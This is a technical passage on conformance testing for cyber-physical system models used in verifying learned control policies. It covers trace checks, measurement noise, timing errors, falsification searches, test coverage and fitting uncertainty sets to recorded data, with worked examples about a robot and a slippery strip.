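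The check should evaluate the same formula that the solver receives, not a second version written for the test. The misprinted rule in Eliyahu and colleagues' toy example requires the two inputs of a single state to be within ½ of each other, so any recorded state whose inputs differ by more than that would have exposed the error.

### With hidden states or disturbances

Often the log lacks part of the state, or the model has disturbances that nobody can measure. The check must then determine whether any admissible values of the missing quantities reproduce the whole trace. For a single trace, Hartung and colleagues define this check as a search for states, disturbances and measurement errors that are consistent with the recorded inputs and measurements, satisfy the model's equations at every step and stay within its bounds.

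For a linear model this is a linear feasibility problem. Let xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ + wₖ be the equation of motion and yₖ = Cxₖ + vₖ the measurement, with bounds w̄ and v̄ on the components of the disturbance and the measurement error. The trace conforms if there are states x₀, …, x_K such that

> x₀ ∈ X₀,
> −w̄ ≤ xₖ₊₁ − Axₖ − Buₖ ≤ w̄ for k = 0, …, K − 1,
> −v̄ ≤ yₖ − Cxₖ ≤ v̄ for k = 0, …, K.

The inputs and outputs are numbers from the log, so only the states are unknown. If the start set is a box, every condition is a linear inequality, and a linear-programming solver can determine whether any states satisfy them all. Lützow and colleagues use equivalent constraints to identify uncertainty sets, but they treat the sizes of the sets as unknowns too. If those sizes are fixed, their program can be used to check a given model.

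A piecewise-linear model has different equations in different regions, and if the state is hidden, nobody knows for certain which equation applied. This calls for an SMT solver, which decides whether arithmetic constraints joined by "and" and "or" have a solution. Take a model that includes the slippery strip between 7.8 and 7.85 m, has no other disturbance, and allows the position sensor an error of 3 cm. The query then requires, for every step k,

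> (7.8 ≤ xₖ ≤ 7.85 and xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + 1.1uₖ) or ((xₖ < 7.8 or xₖ > 7.85) and xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + uₖ),

together with |yₖ − xₖ| ≤ 0.03 for every reading. Suppose the log shows 7.79, then a command of 2, then 10.01. A script that picked the equation from the reading would conclude that the robot was off the strip and should have ended near 9.79. The solver finds that the robot may have been at 7.81, on the strip, and ended at 10.01, so the model allows the trace.

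This query uses the same transition constraints as the verification query, but replaces the policy network with the recorded actions and the unsafe set with the recorded outputs. The desired answer is now "satisfiable", which means that the model can produce the trace.

For nonlinear models, a pass is easier to establish than a failure. Hartung and colleagues use a fast approximate method to propose a disturbance sequence, simulate the model with it and compute the remaining measurement errors. If everything is within bounds, the trace passes, no matter how the sequence was found. (The simulation has numerical errors of its own, which a sound reachability computation could bound.) If something is out of bounds, a better disturbance sequence may still exist, so the search can't prove a violation. Lützow and colleagues evaluate their nonlinear models with a local search that has the same limitation,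 so they treat the share of traces it reproduces as a lower bound on the share the model can reproduce.

### Why the steps must share their hidden values

Checking each pair of consecutive readings separately can miss a mismatch that a check of the whole trace detects. Suppose that in the model, a robot stays exactly where it is when u = 0, and the sensor error is at most 5 cm. A robot that should be standing still logs positions of 0.00, 0.08 and 0.16 m. The first two readings fit a true position between 0.03 and 0.05 m, and the last two fit one between 0.11 and 0.13 m. Each pair passes, but no single position fits all three readings, because the robot is creeping forward.

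Reachset conformance shares even less between steps. In the constraints of Lützow and colleagues, each time step gets its own complete history of hidden values, starting from the initial state, whereas trace conformance uses one history for all steps. Trace conformance is stricter but has fewer hidden unknowns. For a ten-step trace of their pendulum, it has 32, compared with 185 for reachset conformance.

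The check should hold an unknown value constant across steps exactly when the query does. Suppose the query contains an unknown wheel factor between 0.9 and 1.1 that stays constant during a run, and a trace records moves of 2.2 m and 1.8 m under the same 2 m command. The first move requires a factor of 1.1 and the second a factor of 0.9, so the trace should fail. If the query allows the factor to change at every step, the same trace should pass.

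### Measurement noise

Now suppose the robot's position sensor has an error of up to 5 cm. The residual uses two readings, so it can be off by up to 10 cm. A robot that respects the model's limit of 0.1 m can then show a residual of 0.2 m and be wrongly flagged as a violation. Raising the limit to 0.2 m removes these false alarms, but the robot that overshoots by 10% now also passes unless the sensor errors push its residual above 0.2 m.

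Checking the whole trace largely resolves this dilemma, because the overshoot grows with each step while the sensor error stays bounded. Over three driving steps, the model allows up to 0.3 m of extra travel, and the errors in the first and last readings add at most 0.1 m, so the measured excess should be at most 0.4 m. The real robot travels 0.6 m too far, so the measured excess is at least 0.5 m, which is more than any admissible combination of disturbances and sensor errors can produce.

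Hartung and colleagues had the same problem with their car. If the model has to follow noisy measurements exactly, the computed disturbances are much too large. Allowing for measurement errors, such as 5 cm in position, let them shrink the disturbance sets by roughly an order of magnitude and still explain the traces.

The bound on the sensor error should come from a separate source, since any trace fits the model if the allowed error is large enough. Hartung and colleagues compared the car's satellite positioning with measurements from a tracking tachymeter, a surveying instrument that follows a marker on the car's roof. The tachymeter worked only below 6 m/s.

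Lützow and colleagues point out that guarantees obtained from noisy data apply to the measured quantities, not the true ones. If someone fits the robot's disturbance bound to noisy readings and then proves that no reading exceeds 9.95 m, the robot's true position could still be 10.00 m, which counts as unsafe.

### Clocks and resampling

Suppose the robot behaves exactly as the model predicts, but the logger records each position 0.1 s after the decision it belongs to. While the robot drives at a steady 2 m/s, every recorded position is 0.2 m too high, but the differences between positions are still correct. The delay causes two false violations, a residual of 0.2 m in the step before the robot sets off and one of −0.2 m in its last driving step.

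It is safer to measure the clock offset with an event that both clocks record, such as a knock on the chassis, than to shift the position signal until the residuals are as small as possible. If the robot responds 0.1 s late and the query assumes no delay, that shift removes a genuine violation. For the same reason, the offset should not be adjusted after it is measured.

The check can also allow a tolerance in time. Aerts, Mousavi and Reniers implemented a sample-by-sample version of (τ, ε)-closeness, which has separate tolerances for time (τ) and value (ε), in *A Tool Prototype for Model-Based Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*. The user chooses both tolerances. For the robot, τ = 0.1 s can hide a position error of 0.2 m while it is moving, which is as large as the overshoot of one step, so τ should not exceed the known clock error. The tool can also compute the smallest ε for a given τ.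 Repeating this for several values of τ helps with diagnosis, because if ε drops sharply once τ reaches some small value, the mismatch is mostly a delay.

Resampling can hide or create violations in the same way. The Passat's signals arrived at different rates, only some at 100 Hz, and the query's step length may match none of them. If the robot's position is available only every two seconds, for example, filling the gaps by linear interpolation can hide a violation between samples or create one that never happened.

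- The robot moves 2.2 m and then 1.8 m under two commands of 2 m. Interpolation gives two moves of 2.0 m, and two real violations disappear.
- The robot stands still for a second and then moves 2 m, exactly as commanded. Interpolation gives two moves of 1 m, with residuals of 1 and −1.

Treating the missing position as an unknown for the solver avoids the false alarm in the second case. The trace in the first case still passes, but now because the data are inconclusive rather than because of an invented measurement.

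### Models under which any controller is safe

A model can exclude so much behaviour that a "safe" verdict is worthless, and the available logs may not show this. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) identifies two modelling errors with this effect. The longer *On proving that an unsafe controller is not proven safe* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2024) works through both for a car that has to stop before an obstacle.

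The theorem prover KeYmaera X proved a faulty car controller safe because the environment model moved the obstacle out of the car's way. The model gives the obstacle a new position in every round, on condition that the car can still brake in time. This condition seems reasonable because no controller can avoid an obstacle that appears right in front of a moving car. However, the controller only checks that full acceleration for one more period would not take the car past the obstacle. Suppose the period is one second and the car stands 1 m from the obstacle. The controller approves an acceleration of 1.8 m/s², and a second later the car has travelled 0.9 m and is moving at 1.8 m/s. Braking at 3 m/s² takes 0.54 m, but only 0.1 m is left. A real obstacle would stay where it is, and the car would hit it. In the model, the condition rules out an obstacle at 1 m, so the obstacle has to move farther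 away.

A log of this drive would fail the check, because the obstacle is at 1 m both before and after the period, and the model has no such transition. But that log would exist only after the accident. The simplest repair is to add a default case that always allows the obstacle to stay where it is. Selvaraj and colleagues also prove a more general condition, that every move on the modeller's written list must be possible for the environment in every state the proof's invariant admits.

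The other modelling error that Selvaraj and colleagues describe is an assumption that makes the safety controller unnecessary. The controller is supposed to override the planner when its requests are dangerous. But if the model assumes that the planner never asks for more travel in one period than the car's braking distance, the car is safe whatever the controller does. Selvaraj and colleagues detect this error by removing the controller from the model and repeating the proof. If the car can still be proved safe, the original proof did not verify the controller.

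Both errors have counterparts in a K-step query, and two extra solver runs catch the worst cases:

1. Drop the unsafe condition and ask for any run of K steps. If there is none, the assumptions contradict each other and every policy is "safe". (A recorded run of K steps under the policy that passes the trace check also rules this out.)
2. Replace the policy with a free choice among its possible actions. If the answer is still "safe", the verdict owes nothing to the policy.

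The robot's model passes both solver checks. With free choice of actions, the robot can start at 2 m and drive four times, reaching 10.4 m, so the solver finds a crash that the policy prevents. Selvaraj and colleagues stress that the existence of one run is not enough on its own, because their over-constrained model has many runs. The two solver checks also miss the jumping obstacle. Catching it requires a search for reachable states in which the model leaves out something the environment could plainly do, such as doing nothing.

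### Finding the cause of a failed check

When a trace fails, the log may be wrong, the action may have a different meaning from the one used in the query, or the model may describe the motion incorrectly. The pattern of residuals often narrows down the cause. Suppose the robot starts at 0 and receives the commands 0, 2, 2, 2, 0.

| Cause | Residuals (m) |
| --- | --- |
| The robot moves 10% too far | 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0 |
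| The logger records positions 0.1 s late | 0.2, 0, 0, −0.2, 0 |
| The logger enters commands one row late | 0, 2, 0, 0, −2 |
| The log lacks the third row | 0, 2, (missing), 0, 0 |
| The robot takes u as the position to drive to | 0, 0, −2, −2, −2 |

Timing faults cause errors where the command changes. If the model gives an action the wrong meaning, the errors tend to be large and to vary systematically with the command. A highway simulator described under "Testing the model against a simulator" has such a mismatch.

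Residuals alone can't always show whether the log or the model is wrong. An odometer that reads 10% too high produces the same residuals as a robot that moves 10% too far. Suppose the log records 2.2 m where the model predicts 2.0 m. If a tape measure shows that the robot moved 2.0 m, the log is wrong and the check has shown nothing about the proof. If the tape shows 2.2 m, the robot does something that the model excludes. A second instrument can also reveal sensor faults that look like the system's dynamics. For instance, the yaw angle in the Passat's log seemed to have an almost constant offset, which Hartung and colleagues attributed to the sensor.

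Hartung and colleagues ran the check in two versions, one with the requested inputs and one with the inputs the actuators delivered, to distinguish errors in what an action means from errors in the dynamics. If a trace passes only with the delivered inputs, the equations of motion can explain it, and the error lies between the requested input and the delivered one. In their fitted actuator model, the car's acceleration settles at 0.64 times the sum of the request and 0.32 m/s², so a request for no acceleration produces about 0.2 m/s². This kind of error invalidates a proof just as wrong dynamics would, because the policy controls only the request. Hartung and colleagues therefore make conformance with the requested inputs their final goal.

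Once the log and the actions are in order, it helps to remove the limits on the disturbances and use the solver to find the smallest ones that reproduce the trace. If slightly larger disturbances are enough, the bounds were too tight. If no disturbance of any size works, the model treats as exact an equation that the data do not satisfy. Lützow and colleagues give the example of a pendulum model with measured states in which only the torque and the sensor are uncertain. The next angle must then exactly equal the current angle plus velocity times step length. If a measured pair of states violates this equation, the check fails however large the torque disturbance is, so the model needs a disturbance on the angle itself.

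## Choosing test cases and searching for behaviour the model excludes

A trace check judges only the transitions that someone has recorded, so the choice of tests matters as much as the check itself.

### The states and actions that matter

The test region follows from premise 2. For the robot's four-step proof, it consists of positions up to 7.85 m with a command of 2 and positions from 7.85 m to 8.3 m with a command of 0. It also includes conditions that the state leaves out, such as motor temperature, over the whole range that can occur in operation.

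A solver that only answers queries does not list the reachable states, but a tester can use it to check whether the model can reach a small cell of the state space by putting that cell in place of the unsafe set. If the model can reach the cell, the solver returns a run that leads there, which can serve as a test case. If it can't, the cell does not need testing.

Old logs usually cover different states from those the learned policy visits, because a human operator or an earlier policy produced them. Optimisation also tends to find the places where a model is wrong. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) studies planners that search for good action sequences using a learned world model, a neural network that predicts how the environment will respond. One planner tried 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds and moved towards those with the lowest predicted cost. Longer searches sometimes produced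 plans that had a low predicted cost but failed in the simulator, and no score reliably distinguished these plans from successful ones. A policy trained inside a model may exploit its errors in the same way, so a good fit to old data is weak evidence that the model is accurate in the states the policy visits.

### Random samples, coverage and targeted tests

One confirmed violation in the test region refutes premise 2, no matter how the tester found it. The methods differ in what a tester can conclude from finding no violations.

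| How the tests are chosen | What follows if all of them pass |
| --- | --- |
| Random draws from expected operation | Violations are probably rare in operation of that kind |
| Even coverage of the test region | Any remaining violation lies between the test points or depends on something the tests did not vary |
| Active search for a violation | This search, with this budget, found none |
| An input designed to expose a particular fault | The target system does not have that fault |

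In the robot example, the slippery strip lies between 7.8 and 7.85 m. If a tester places the robot at 100 random positions between 0 and 8.3 m and gives the policy's command at each, there is about a 55% chance that all 100 miss the strip. A grid with a spacing of 5 cm needs 167 positions and is certain to hit it. The grid is better here because the state has only one dimension. Aurora's state has 30 numbers, and testing every combination of just two values for each would take more than a billion tests.

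Coverage should be measured over states. Rausch and Oehlerking warn that good coverage of the inputs may still give poor coverage of the states. For the robot, if the start position and three commands are all drawn at random between 0 and 2, the undisturbed model reaches 7.8 m or beyond in about one run in 240,000, compared with one run in ten under the policy.

Some tools therefore steer towards states that earlier tests have covered poorly. Aerts, Reniers and Mousavi, in *Model-Based Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a method by Dang and Nahhal that measures coverage by star discrepancy. Star discrepancy is the largest difference between a box's share of the test points and its share of the volume, taken over all boxes that start at a fixed corner of the state space. The method extends a rapidly-exploring random tree where coverage is low, by repeatedly picking a target state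 and trying to move towards it from the nearest state already visited.

Rausch and Oehlerking point out that even perfect coverage of the model's states assumes that all paths to a state are equivalent for testing. A robot that reaches 5 m with a cold motor may behave differently from one that gets there after an hour's work. Ideally the tests would cover combinations of model states and target-system states, but nobody can enumerate the hidden states of a black box. Counting how many of the policy's neurons the tests activate does not solve this, because it measures the policy and premise 2 is about the environment. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) also describes such neural coverage as weak evidence for the safety of a whole system.

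When a tester suspects a particular fault, a designed input can show whether it is present. *Optimal Input Design for Affine Model Discrimination with Applications in Intention-Aware Vehicles* (2017) looks for the least demanding input under which every possible observation fits only one of several candidate models, whatever the initial state and noise. For the robot with a sensor error of up to 5 cm, three moves of 2 m are enough to separate the environment model from a robot that always moves exactly 10% too far. Two moves are too few because a measured excess of 0.3 m would fit both. A robot that overshoots by 7% also violates the model but could pass this test.

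### A search objective for models that allow a set of successors

An active search needs a number that tells it how close each test came to a violation. For a model that allows a set of successors, a suitable number is the signed distance of the observed successor from that set, which is negative inside the set and positive outside. For the robot it is

> g = |x' − x − u| − 0.1.

If the robot moves 10% too far, x' − x = 1.1u, and therefore g = 0.1u − 0.1 for any forward command.

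| Command u (m) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| g (m) | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

A search that starts at u = 0.5 and keeps any change that raises g will end at u = 2, the largest command in its range, where the robot is 10 cm outside the allowed set. The distance g has to be signed, because an ordinary distance would be zero for every command up to 1 and would give the search no direction. The range also has to be limited to commands the policy issues. If the robot accepted a command of 3 and the range included it, the search would find a larger violation there, but this policy never commands 3. The violation at u = 2 is relevant because the policy issues that command at every position up to 7.85 m.

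With several state variables, g can be the largest amount by which any constraint is exceeded, after dividing each constraint by a typical size so that metres and degrees are comparable. If part of the state is hidden, a solver can compute the smallest increase in all the disturbance bounds that would make the trace fit. If repeating a test gives different results, the search should use the largest g observed for that test.

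This objective does not help find the slippery strip. With exact motion elsewhere, g is −0.1 everywhere outside the strip and 0.1 inside it, so no test outside the strip helps locate it, and a search does no better than random guessing. Searches are good at finding errors that grow gradually, but not narrow ones like this.

### Conformance testing as falsification

For deterministic models, Abbas and colleagues turn conformance testing into falsification, the search for a counterexample to a formal property. The property is that the outputs of the model and the implementation are (τ, ε)-close, the relation with separate tolerances for time and value. Each test proceeds as follows:

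1. The optimiser chooses an initial condition and a few numbers that describe an input signal.
2. Both systems run from that initial condition with that input.
3. The tool matches each output sample with the closest sample of the other trace within the time tolerance τ. Let D be the largest difference that remains.
4. The optimiser receives the robustness ε − D and chooses the next test so as to make it smaller. If the robustness is negative, the pair of traces is a counterexample and the search stops.

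(The paper's separate formula for the smallest ε has the minimum and maximum the wrong way round. As printed, it could give zero for two traces that agree only for a moment.)

Describing the input by a few numbers keeps the search manageable but excludes some inputs. If the numbers are throttle positions at ten-second intervals with straight lines between them, the search cannot include a one-second burst. Abbas and colleagues search with simulated annealing, which makes random changes to the test and sometimes accepts a worse one, though less often as the search goes on. This allows the search to leave a local minimum where the robustness is still positive.

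The tool can also estimate the smallest ε for which the systems conform. Two traces that are close for some ε are also close for every larger ε (monotonicity), so the tool can use binary search, running a complete falsification search at each value of ε it tries.

One experiment compared an implementation and a model of a car engine's fuel-control system. The model used polynomials in place of the implementation's lookup tables to make formal analysis easier. The search varied the throttle position over 85 seconds, and the outputs were the air-to-fuel ratio and the commanded fuel. With τ = 0.01, the binary search put the smallest ε between 0.71752 and 0.71832.

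Only the lower end of such an interval is certain, because a counterexample establishes it. The upper end depends on a search that found no counterexample, and the published figures suggest that this search missed one. The reported robustness ranges from −0.0029 to 0.027 over the interval. If robustness is ε − D, as defined in the paper, the value −0.0029 means that some test had a difference D of at least 0.7204. That test would also be a counterexample at ε = 0.71832, but the search that returned 0.027 found no difference above about 0.69.

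In a second experiment, Abbas and colleagues compared a Simulink model of an automatic transmission with a much more detailed commercial engine model with 56 states. After 31 iterations, the binary search put ε between 4.8833 and 4.8834. This precision is only the width of the search interval, and the upper end is subject to the same uncertainty as before. A single ε is also hard to interpret because it covers both engine speed in revolutions per minute and vehicle speed in miles per hour.

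### Bayesian optimisation for an automated car

When only a few tests can be run, it is worth using more computation to choose each one. Rausch and Oehlerking did this with Bayesian optimisation in the European research project UnCoVerCPS. Their method fits a Gaussian process, a type of statistical model, to the results so far. The model predicts the robustness of each untested input, with an uncertainty that grows with distance from earlier tests. The optimiser favours inputs where the predicted robustness is low or the uncertainty is high, so it tests both near earlier near-violations and in regions with few tests.

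The reachset conformance test compared a simple car model with 6 states against a simulation with 26. Both contained the same tracking controller, which steers the car along a reference path. The robustness was 1 at the centre of the simple model's reachable set, 0 on its boundary and negative outside. For three manoeuvres, the search varied the speed, sideways distance and duration. For the double lane change, it also varied the time spent in the other lane.

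The researchers had built the simple model to contain the simulation's behaviour in all 32 corner cases, where every parameter is at its minimum or maximum. They then ran 500 random and 500 guided tests per manoeuvre. None of these tests violated the model. The lowest robustness values, in units of 10⁻⁵, were:

| Manoeuvre | Corner cases | Guided tests | Random tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lane change | 7.02 | 7.09 | 7.78 |
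| Double lane change | 5.30 | 5.38 | 6.28 |
| Swerve | 2.74 | 3.29 | 3.78 |

Guided search came closer to a violation than random testing in every case, but never as close as the corner cases. Robustness fell almost steadily as speed rose, which helps explain why the extremes were the hardest tests. Rausch and Oehlerking conjecture that corner cases may be enough to identify a robust model in some applications. This is plausible for smooth physical models, but the slippery strip shows how testing only corner cases can fail. Intuition about which corner is worst can also be wrong. For the lane change, robustness was lowest at the longest duration, 12 seconds, although a quick lane change seems more demanding.

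Recordings of the real Passat give a stronger reason to include demanding manoeuvres. Models fitted to three of the four recorded manoeuvres also covered the fourth when it was a single or an ordinary double lane change, but not when it was the fast double lane change or the slalom.

The project also tried to use the Gaussian process to decide when to stop testing, by computing the probability that a randomly chosen new test would fail. For the same 500 swerve tests, this probability was 50%, 1% or 0%, depending on a setting that controls how fast uncertainty grows with distance from a test. The setting reflects an assumption about how smoothly the car behaves, one that cannot be inferred from the tests. Rausch and Oehlerking say the setting must come from physical knowledge, and that choosing it for automated driving is still an open problem.

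### Recent searches in simulators and learned models

*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) stands out among recent studies for following up its findings with real flights. Its tool, SaFUZZ, fuzzes small drones in simulation, running them on many varied inputs to provoke failures. The researchers tried to reproduce six simulated faults in the field, and four also occurred on the real drone. The other two were differences between simulator and drone, involving the failsafe and the geofence, a virtual boundary that the drone should respect.

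The four reproduced faults are behaviour that an environment model has to allow, and the two differences show where the simulator poorly predicts what the real drone does. But flying only cases that failed in simulation can't reveal faults that occur only on the real drone. The study also used only a small number of fuzzing specifications.

Other work trains the searcher. *PROWL* (2026) rewards an adversary policy for taking actions whose results a world model predicts badly, and penalises it for straying from a fixed reference policy. With a weak penalty, the adversary swung the camera roughly twice as fast as more tightly constrained versions did, which produced large errors but little that helped to improve the model. A conformance search can waste its budget in the same way if it may choose any state and action. Limiting the search to the test region is stricter than a penalty, because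 it excludes irrelevant violations altogether.

Coverage and search can also be combined. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes FalsifyAI, a tool for systems with neural controllers. Its outer loop uses coverage to choose promising starting inputs, and its inner loop changes each one step by step to lower robustness. FalsifyAI searches for violations of a safety specification, but the same loops could use the signed distance g as their objective.

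### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In a closed-loop test, the policy chooses the actions, so the robot receives only commands of 0 and 2, each at the positions where the policy gives it. This is efficient for checking the current proof, and variables missing from the state take values that occur in operation. But the tester controls only the start and the surroundings. To test the position 7.82 m, the tester has to find a start from which the policy takes the robot there.

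The policy also chooses the action based on the state. Suppose the robot overshoots on every move below 7.85 m and stands still beyond that point. The closed-loop data do not show whether the command or the floor causes the overshoot, because they include no moves beyond 7.85 m. The current proof fails either way, but anyone repairing the model or planning to retrain the policy needs to know the cause. A new policy that commands 1.5 would use an untested action.

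Open-loop tests avoid these restrictions because the tester chooses the commands in advance. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends replaying identical command sequences in simulation and on hardware to diagnose errors in the dynamics, and warns that a closed loop amplifies any gap between the two. A tracking controller may instead hide an error in the equations of motion by correcting deviations before they grow, but a replay exposes the error.

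To test one-step conformance, a tester can put the robot at 7.82 m, send a command of 2 and measure where it stops. Removing the wall first is sensible and does not change how the robot moves. Each step of a recorded run also provides one such test.

However, placing a system in a chosen state can create artificial conditions. A simulator may reset the robot's position but leave its wheels at rest when they would still be turning in operation, so the residual would reflect a situation that never occurs. To avoid this, the tester can let the policy drive the robot close to the desired state and then replace its next command.

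### What a failed search leaves open

Search results vary from run to run. Abbas and colleagues compared a navigation benchmark with 15 altered versions of it, running 20 searches of up to 500 tests for each version. For one version, 13 searches found a violation and 7 did not. A tester who ran a single search would have had about a one-in-three chance of wrongly concluding that the systems conform. Three independent searches would all miss the violation about 4% of the time. These rates can be estimated only because some searches found the violation, so the miss rate for an undiscovered fault is unknown.

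Such misses also occur in newer benchmarks. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) used safety formulas for models of a bicycle, a kite, a quadcopter and an F-16, selected so that simulated annealing would find a violation in 55% to 90% of runs. The remaining runs missed an existing violation. Because the formulas were selected to produce this range, the figures do not indicate how often searches fail in general.

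When a search finds no behaviour that the model excludes, a tester can learn more from that result by planting a known fault, such as a 10% overshoot, in a copy of the simulator and repeating the search. If the search misses the planted fault, its failure to find anything in the original means little. If it finds the fault quickly, that is some evidence that the original has no similar faults, but it could still have one confined to a narrow region.

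For finite-state systems, passing a test suite can prove that an implementation conforms to its model. The Wp method, described in *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World* (2026), produces a suite that exposes every difference between the two, provided the implementation has at most k more states than the model. The testing effort grows exponentially with k. *Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability* (2025) extends this kind of guarantee to conformance defined by a distance and a threshold. A scheduler with a small queue might satisfy such a bound on its states, but a robot with continuous position and motor temperature does not. Proving the robot's conformance with finitely many tests therefore requires another assumption, such as a limit on how quickly the residual can change between neighbouring states.

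## Enlarging the model until it contains the measurements

If a correct log contains a trace that the environment model cannot produce, the model has to change. Better equations may help, but no equations describe a physical machine exactly. Conformant identification keeps the existing equations, called the nominal model, and adds bounded uncertainties to them. It then looks for the smallest uncertainty sets that let the model produce every measured trace.

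Ordinary system identification looks for the parameters that minimize the average error, which does not bound the largest error. Set-membership methods use error bounds, but the user has to set these in advance. Lützow and Althoff (2024) explain in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* that a bound that is too large admits too many models, while one that is too small may leave no parameters that fit the data. Conformant identification instead computes the bounds from the data.

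*Zono-Conformal Prediction* (2025) traces the approach to work by Althoff and Dolan in 2012. Some later methods minimise the uncertainty sets, and others minimise the reachable sets that result from them. Minimising the reachable sets suits verification better, because a small disturbance early in a run can grow into a large deviation later, which the proof has to account for.

Most of these methods fix the nominal model first, because this makes the computation much easier. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) proves that, for linear systems, finding only the additive uncertainty sets is a linear program, which standard solvers handle reliably. If the dynamics are unknown too, the problem is generally nonlinear.

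### Fitting the robot's model by hand

Take the robot that moves 10% too far, and give its model two uncertainties, an error δ in how far it moves per metre commanded and an additive disturbance w:

> x' = x + (1 + δ)u + w, with |δ| ≤ a and |w| ≤ b.

The task is to find a and b. The model allows a recorded transition exactly when its residual is at most a|u| + b in size. In the log from the trace check, the commands were 0.5, 1, 0 and 2 m and the residuals 0.05, 0.10, 0 and 0.20 m, so the conditions are

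> 0.05 ≤ 0.5a + b, 0.10 ≤ a + b, 0 ≤ b, 0.20 ≤ 2a + b.

Let a bound the gain error and b bound the additive disturbance. The model contains the measurements with either a = 0, b = 0.2 or a = 0.1, b = 0, and the non-zero bound cannot be reduced in either case. To choose between them, we need a measure of size, such as how much each model widens the range of possible positions over a few planned runs. The additive disturbance widens the range by 0.4 m at every step. The gain error widens it by 0.2|u|, which is also 0.4 m for a 2 m move but zero for a stop. The two models are therefore the same size if the planned runs contain only 2 m moves, but the gain-error model is smaller if any run also includes a stop. The planned runs contribute no measurements, but they affect which model is selected, so they should resemble the runs that the verification query covers.

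Because the range of δ is centred on zero, the gain-error solution allows gains from 0.9 to 1.1, even though the robot never moved less than commanded. Lützow and Althoff also let the program shift the centre of each set. With this log, the shift would reduce the range to a single gain of 1.1, which fits all four transitions but allows no variation between moves. Four noise-free rows are too few to rule out such variation. A range from 1 to 1.1 is a reasonable compromise, since it also covers a robot that moves exactly as commanded.

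### How ConfID finds the sets

ConfID, a method by Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, automates this for whole traces and for models with many states. The user supplies a nominal model, which may be nonlinear, and a list of directions in which uncertainty may act.

The uncertainty sets are zonotopes. A zonotope consists of all points

> c + λ₁g₁ + … + λₙgₙ, with every λᵢ between −1 and 1,

where c is the centre and the vectors gᵢ are called generators. In the plane, two perpendicular generators give a rectangle, and three in different directions give a hexagon. ConfID centres its sets on zero deviation and multiplies each generator by a scaling factor αᵢ ≥ 0. The generators stay fixed, so the program only has to find the scaling factors. The pendulum model has five, which are the half-widths of the uncertainty in the initial angle, the initial velocity, the torque, the change in angle and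 the sensor reading.

The procedure is as follows:

1. Simulate the nominal model for each test case without any disturbance, and linearise it around this reference run.
2. Subtract the predicted outputs from the measured ones, which gives a vector of deviations d.
3. Require that disturbances β exist with d = Mβ and |βᵢ| ≤ αᵢ. The matrix M comes from the linearisation and describes how much each disturbance moves each output.
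4. Among all scaling factors that meet this requirement for every test case, choose those with the smallest reachable output sets, added up over a separate list of evaluation runs.

Each disturbance is a product αᵢλᵢ of two unknowns, which a linear program can't handle. ConfID treats the product as a single unknown βᵢ, so the condition |λᵢ| ≤ 1 becomes |βᵢ| ≤ αᵢ, which is linear.

The program is nearly the same for all three conformance relations. A trace fit uses one vector β for the whole test case, a reachset fit uses one per time step, and a one-step fit uses one per measured transition.

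### Compensating for the linearisation error

The verification query may contain the original nonlinear model, which can fail to reach measurements that its linearisation reaches. In one of ConfID's test systems, a quadrotor, the thrust of each rotor is proportional to the square of its command, and at a command of 1 the rotors just carry the weight. With an unknown command error w, the thrust relative to hovering is (1 + w)², which linearises to 1 + 2w. If a test measures a thrust of 0.6, the linear program returns |w| ≤ 0.2, because 1 − 2 · 0.2 = 0.6. But with this bound, the lowest thrust the nonlinear model can reach is 0.8² = 0.64.

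The linearisation error here is w², which lies between 0 and 0.04. ConfID adds another disturbance e to the model, with the opposite sign, so e lies between −0.04 and 0. This disturbance can cancel the linearisation error, so the nonlinear model can now reach 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.6. The drawback is a larger set, which now runs from 0.6 to 1.44. For most models the exact range of the error can't be calculated, so ConfID uses an upper bound computed from second derivatives.

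Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff tested this compensation on the quadrotor with disturbances from a quarter to four times their normal size. With compensation, the nonlinear model reproduced all the training data at every size. Without it, the share of unseen test cases covered under one-step conformance fell from about 90% with the smallest disturbances to 70% with the largest. The models fitted for reachset or trace conformance lost much less coverage, because the disturbances of a whole trace can account for most of the error. Compensation enlarged the sets by 7% to 30%.

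A reachability algorithm usually overestimates the reachable set, so a measurement can lie in the computed set even though the model cannot produce it. Lützow and Althoff therefore require the verification algorithm to overestimate at least as much as the one used for identification. A solver that answers an unrolled query by examining exact runs does not overestimate at all, so it could miss behaviour that the engineers measured. ConfID avoids this by placing the measurements in a set that the nonlinear model can definitely reach.

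### Models fitted for different relations

Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff compared the three relations on two simulated systems and a real one. The simulated pendulum was 5% longer than its nominal model assumed, and the simulated quadrotor had 5% more mass and rotational inertia. The real data came from a six-joint KUKA KR300 industrial robot arm. For each system, they drew 200 test cases for fitting and 100 new ones for evaluation, and repeated this 50 times. The table gives the average share of new test cases whose complete output trace the model reproduced. The last column compares the width of the quadrotor's reachable sets with that of the reachset-fitted model.

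| Relation used for fitting | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Robot arm | Relative set width, quadrotor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reachset conformance | 0% | 0% | 98% | 1.00 |
| Trace conformance | 98% | 97% | 98% | 1.01 |
| One-step conformance | 100% | 100% | at least 98% | 1.67 |

For the pendulum and the quadrotor, the reachset-fitted models reproduced none of the new traces, even though their reachable sets were almost as large as those of the trace-fitted models. It would therefore be hard to tell from a plot of the reachable sets whether a model is suitable for an unrolled query.

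A robot stands still, and its position sensor reads 0.04, −0.04 and 0.04 m. In one model, the sensor is perfect and the starting position is unknown but within 0.04 m of zero. In another, the robot starts exactly at zero and the sensor has an error of up to 0.04 m. Both models have the same reachable set at every step, from −0.04 to 0.04 m, so a reachset fit cannot distinguish them. A trace fit rules out the model with the perfect sensor, because that model can only produce three equal readings.

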